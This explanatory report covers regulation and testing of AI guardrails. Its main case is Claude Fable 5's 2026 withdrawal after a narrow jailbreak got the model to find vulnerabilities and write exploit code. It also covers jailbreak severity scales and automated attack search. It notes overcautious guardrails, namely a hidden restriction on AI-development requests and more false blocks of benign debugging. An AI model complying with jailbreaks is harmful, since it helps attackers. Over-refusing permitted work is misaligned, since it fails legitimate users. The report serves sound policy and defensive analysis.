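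Employees are the most likely to know about a violation, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report one to the authorities. The fines are small, though. According to the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. A company proven to have lied about a weapons safeguard would probably lose far more money from customers leaving.

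| Rule | Who attacks | Attack budget | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer or outside testers | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified staff and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | "Adequate" resources, with 20 business days as an example | Not required by name, but techniques must be state of the art |
| California's SB 53 | The developer describes its own approach | Not specified | Not specified |

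New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies heavily on developers publishing their own safety protocols and reporting serious incidents. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could be valuable if the job includes judging whether a company's tests were hard enough, but would add little by only checking that the company ran the tests it chose.

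Legislators could reasonably leave the details of testing out of the law. If a law had required the best automated attacks of 2024, developers might still be testing with programs that couldn't hold a conversation. If it had required a fixed number of queries, developers would soon optimize for passing that test rather than for security. A regulator could avoid this by setting the attacker's resources and letting independent testers choose the method, so that developers would know the standard in advance but not the attacks. For example, the rule might require a guardrail to withstand any attack that a specialist team can develop in three months with $50,000 of computing power.

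### Outside pressure that rewards robustness

UK AISI's tests showed that biological misuse is one of the areas developers defend best. Customers rarely see a failure in this area, whereas anyone can take a screenshot of an offensive answer. If developers cared only about visible failures, they would probably have defended against offensive answers better than against biological misuse.

Concern about the severity of a biological attack is one explanation. Another is that governments and researchers watch this field closely, and every signatory of the EU Code has to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In that case, developers are still responding to outsiders, but these outsiders know how to find weaknesses, so improving a guardrail's public reputation also means making it more robust.

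Rankings and contests can have a similar effect. FAR.AI's ranking gave developers a public reason to fix weaknesses that few customers would have found, and OpenAI changed its classifiers after detailed reports from UK AISI. In the effort example, these tests increase the credit a developer gets for resisting search. But if a ranking ignores false positives, a developer can climb it by refusing legitimate requests more often.

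Outside testing gives developers a stronger incentive to improve their guardrails if they can't control the results. Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected developers' accounts of their pre-release testing. In one account, outside testers chose their own methods, from human red-teaming to automated tests, but the company's staff then rated the severity of the findings and wrote internal reports on them. The staff may have been fair, but readers have to trust that they didn't understate serious findings.

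The EU Code gives independent testers some useful protections after a model's release. Signatories can't train on the testers' inputs without permission, which makes it harder to teach a model the answers to a test. They also can't retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This gives developers time to fix dangerous weaknesses without letting them suppress embarrassing ones.

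Some developers already publish results that make their guardrails look worse. OpenAI reported UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic reported that outside experts had beaten one of its classifier designs. These disclosures count against the claim that the two companies knowingly hide weak guardrails, although Anthropic put its result in a footnote, where few customers would see it.

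## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it, because the US government had learned of one way to bypass its guardrails. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier. This is one of the few cases in which outside information led so directly to a change in a deployed guardrail, although much of what is known about the change comes from Anthropic.

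### The launch

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order* describes Fable 5 as the version for general users, with strict safeguards, and Mythos 5 as a version with fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, received Mythos 5. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a request, it goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.

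According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It also began requiring customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Some customers disliked this policy, which Anthropic says has real costs for its business.

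Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and the company's own teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't break the hours down by group or separate human from automated attacks, so this total, like others of its kind, can't be used to compare the two methods.

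Anthropic said at launch that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring. But the government lost confidence over a narrow jailbreak, a kind that the testers' main pass rule didn't cover.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on requests about AI development, which caused its first controversy. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision within days. The company said visible guardrails are easier to probe and so produce more false positives.

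That reasoning fits the evidence on automated search, since a program learns less if it can't tell when it has triggered a guardrail. Once the restriction is visible, the developer can compensate by also blocking requests similar to the harmful ones, but this blocks more legitimate requests too. However, a customer who doesn't know about a restriction can't report a mistake or take the work elsewhere. The users had a good case for making the restriction visible, though the change probably made the guardrail a little easier to attack by automated search.

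### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

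The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The order was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because export controls determine who may use a technology, and an American who knew the jailbreak could have kept using it under the order's terms. The order affected the guardrail indirectly, by giving Anthropic a strong reason to satisfy the government so that it could sell the model again.

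On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a limited group of US organisations, which GovConWire describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

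### Three positions

The government cited national security. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific concern and that, by the evening of 12 June, officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His post confirms a review took place but doesn't explain what officials had feared or why they changed their minds.

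Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, which led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business, then helped review the evidence. Anthropic didn't say in its posts how the report reached the government or whether Amazon considered the finding dangerous.

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had seen involved a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Its fuller account of 30 June also covers the exploit code, which the first statement didn't mention. It reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same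 exploit demonstration. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing, because anyone can download Kimi K2.7 and run it without a company watching. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the jailbreak as minor at most, but Techzine acknowledged that it knew very little about the specifics, so the article adds little independent evidence.

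The weak point in Anthropic's argument is its test of other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The results show that those vulnerabilities were easy to find, but not that the same method would have failed on harder ones that only Fable 5 could have found. An outsider would most want to check Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, and that jailbreaks reported by then had got through only in the range of mostly harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution.

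Officials who had heard about the bypass three days after launch might reasonably have worried that a narrow method would soon become a broad one. UK AISI's testers have repeatedly developed early findings into universal jailbreaks when given time. But the officials could have asked for a test of harder targets or set a deadline for a fix. Anthropic objected that withdrawing any model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. AISI's record supports this, since it had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in every system covered by its 2025 report.

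Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted the law to set out a transparent process with a technical basis. The next table groups the main claims by the evidence for them.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The government restricted Fable 5 and later lifted the restriction | Anthropic's account of the order, and Lutnick's public statement on the approval |
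| Amazon's report led to the order | Anthropic's account, which news outlets repeated |
| Weaker models could do everything shown in the report | Anthropic's own tests |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic's own tests |
| CAISI considers the safeguards very strong | Anthropic's description of CAISI's view |
| No universal jailbreak was known by 30 June | Anthropic's account; FAR.AI's fixed attacks also found none in July |

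### A classifier for one technique

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier now blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

To support "over 99%" with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes, or about 475 with one. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts testers made or how much the attempts varied.

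The percentage also doesn't show whether the attacks that still succeed are spread evenly across requests or confined to a few unusual ones. Anthropic's statement that the answers these attacks obtain are of little use matters at least as much as the 99% figure, but that statement depends on how the company graded the answers.

Even a rate of 100% wouldn't show much about how well the guardrail withstands automated search, because a search can try techniques other than the one in the report. The bookshop's owner could train the chatbot to refuse every wording of the question about the worst dinner host, which exposed a poisoner. A program that tries thousands of other questions might then find that asking who shouldn't be left alone with the teapot exposes the poisoner too. The training might also make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, such as a request for novels with good dinner parties.

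Anthropic says Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, even a small increase in the error rate would affect many more programmers than attackers.

A later post makes this cost clearer. In it, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, offer attackers much more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
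- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits and testing a company's network by breaking into it, are part of many security professionals' jobs. Anthropic expects to block them until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a precaution.
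- Benign uses include debugging and fixing simple flaws. The classifiers aren't supposed to block these at all.

By Anthropic's account, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained is low-risk. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic called the reported behaviour routine defensive work, but exploit development is on its high-risk list, and it says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic would presumably answer that even Haiku 4.5 could write this one. Whatever the exploit's category, the fix made the classifier block more debugging requests, which Anthropic's list describes as harmless.

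The fallback makes the benefit look even smaller. A request that the new classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse. But if Anthropic's comparison is accurate, the guardrail now sends the request to a model that can answer it as well as Fable 5 can.

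Anthropic had described the technique as harmless and acknowledged that blocking it would inconvenience customers, but blocked it anyway. This is good evidence that the government's order, rather than the company's own view of the danger, caused the change. It doesn't show that Anthropic neglected hidden weaknesses, although staff who work on a fix to satisfy a regulator can't spend the same hours on resistance to search, as in the model of a worker with several tasks. It also doesn't suggest that Anthropic was misrepresenting a weak guardrail as strong, since the company had publicly predicted this kind of jailbreak.

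### What CAISI tested

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which Lutnick runs. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".

That verdict covers both the version the government had restricted and the version it approved, so it doesn't show that the new classifier made an important difference. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, the case for the order was weaker than it appeared. Alternatively, the government may have been worried about one specific gap in a system its experts otherwise admired.

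Anthropic doesn't describe CAISI's attack methods or results, or say how many attempts its researchers made or how much time they had. Without these details, "extraordinarily strong" is too vague to check. Anthropic also doesn't say whether CAISI used an adaptive search program, which would have been the most informative test after a fix aimed at one technique.

Officials may get more information of this kind, because Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with the tests, and share significant jailbreaks and the fixes for them. The US government had already helped test Fable 5 before launch, so early access alone doesn't prevent a dispute. The two sides also needed a way to agree on how serious a jailbreak was.

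### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic drew the same conclusion and began work on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early draft at the start of July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

Anthropic's draft adds up scores on four criteria:

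1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
2. Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
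4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the total gives a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance when the developer has no quick fix or when several findings are more dangerous together.

In the case of Amazon's finding, Anthropic reports that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The capability gain is therefore zero, which makes the rating CJS-0 regardless of how many tasks the method worked on or how hard it was to find. If the method had also revealed a serious flaw that no other model could find, scoring would have continued through the other three criteria, and reviewers could have raised the rating because of that flaw, even if the method was narrow and unreliable.

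The incident that prompted the scale would therefore have received its lowest rating. That isn't necessarily self-serving, because a jailbreak that only unlocks what a free model already provides is less urgent. A government that used the scale might also have responded more mildly. But the rating depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, and Anthropic, whose product was at stake, made that comparison. Under the scale, the disagreement would have been about whether Anthropic's comparison was fair instead of whether the jailbreak was severe.

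Researchers who report jailbreaks have complained about this sort of control. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but contest their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so he has direct experience and an interest in giving testers more influence. A shared scale would help much more if an outsider could run the comparison and publish the score than if the developer assigned every score itself. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne and is creating a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock.

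Because gain is measured against what is already available, one developer's badly guarded model also lowers the scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models. This accurately reflects the attacker's options, since attackers could use the weak model instead. But if every developer relied on this reasoning, each could give jailbreaks of its own model a low priority by pointing to the others.

### The Frontier Model Forum's first version

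In early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft and noted that Anthropic was a founding member of the Forum, but the site had no confirmation that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. Both frameworks use four criteria and a baseline that moves as available tools improve.

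| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Zero ends the scoring | Most important criterion; limits how high or low the overall rating can go |
| Top mark for gain | Expert-level output, or major acceleration of experts, with severe consequences | Attack ability similar to that of a model without safeguards |
| Ease of use | Effort and skill needed once the technique is known | From close steering by a skilled person to automated attacks by a novice |
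| Lowest mark for discovery | Months of specialist work, or a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential | Very high spending on queries, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
| Top mark for discovery | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum scores each criterion from zero to three. It stresses that a zero means ordinary security practices and platform policies should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless. Amazon's finding would again get zero for capability gain if Anthropic's tests were accurate.

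In *Explained*, Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. Both projects resemble CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI developers should learn from two decades of experience with CVSS and related systems. One related system, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, which security teams need to know separately from how much damage it could do.

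### Rating discovery by a program

Neither framework directly rates how easily a program could find a jailbreak. The Forum's version comes closer because it includes the cost of queries, so a jailbreak found by a cheap, unsteered search on an ordinary account shouldn't get the lowest mark for discovery. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers could also give such a jailbreak a high mark on the grounds that it might as well be public, but they would have to make that judgment themselves.

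UK AISI's automated attack shows how difficult this is to score. It worked on biology questions, so neither cyber scale applies directly. An equivalent attack for cybersecurity would score zero for discoverability under Anthropic's draft, because the method took specialists months to develop. The Forum could also justify a zero, since AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Yet someone who already had the program and suitable accounts could find a jailbreak for a few hundred dollars.

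The right score therefore depends on whether the attacker already has the program, and it could change suddenly if someone leaked the code. A reviewer could give separate scores for attackers with and without the program, and update them when new tools become public.

Retries cause a similar problem. In its first outline of the criteria, on 30 June, Anthropic proposed a low score for ease of weaponization when a jailbreak needs skilled prompting and many retries. That makes sense for a person typing prompts by hand, but a program can retry 500 times overnight, so the number of retries matters to an automated attacker mainly because of the price of the queries and the risk of a ban. However, the outline defines the criterion by human effort, so a reviewer who took that literally would ignore retries that a program handles.

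Both scales also rate one jailbreak at a time, while a search program can keep producing new ones. Suppose a program finds a different narrow jailbreak for each of 200 hacking tasks, at $50 each. Each jailbreak might score zero for breadth, but together they would cost $10,000 and help an attacker with all 200 tasks, much as a universal jailbreak would. Anthropic lets reviewers raise the level for findings that are worse in combination, which could cover this case, but only if someone reports enough of the 200 jailbreaks for reviewers to see the pattern.

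The developer could train a classifier against each jailbreak and truthfully report that it blocks every one of them over 99% of the time, even while the attack program kept finding replacements for $50 each. To learn whether the fixes made new jailbreaks more expensive to find, a tester would have to rerun the same search with the same budget after each fix and record whether the next jailbreak cost more than the last.
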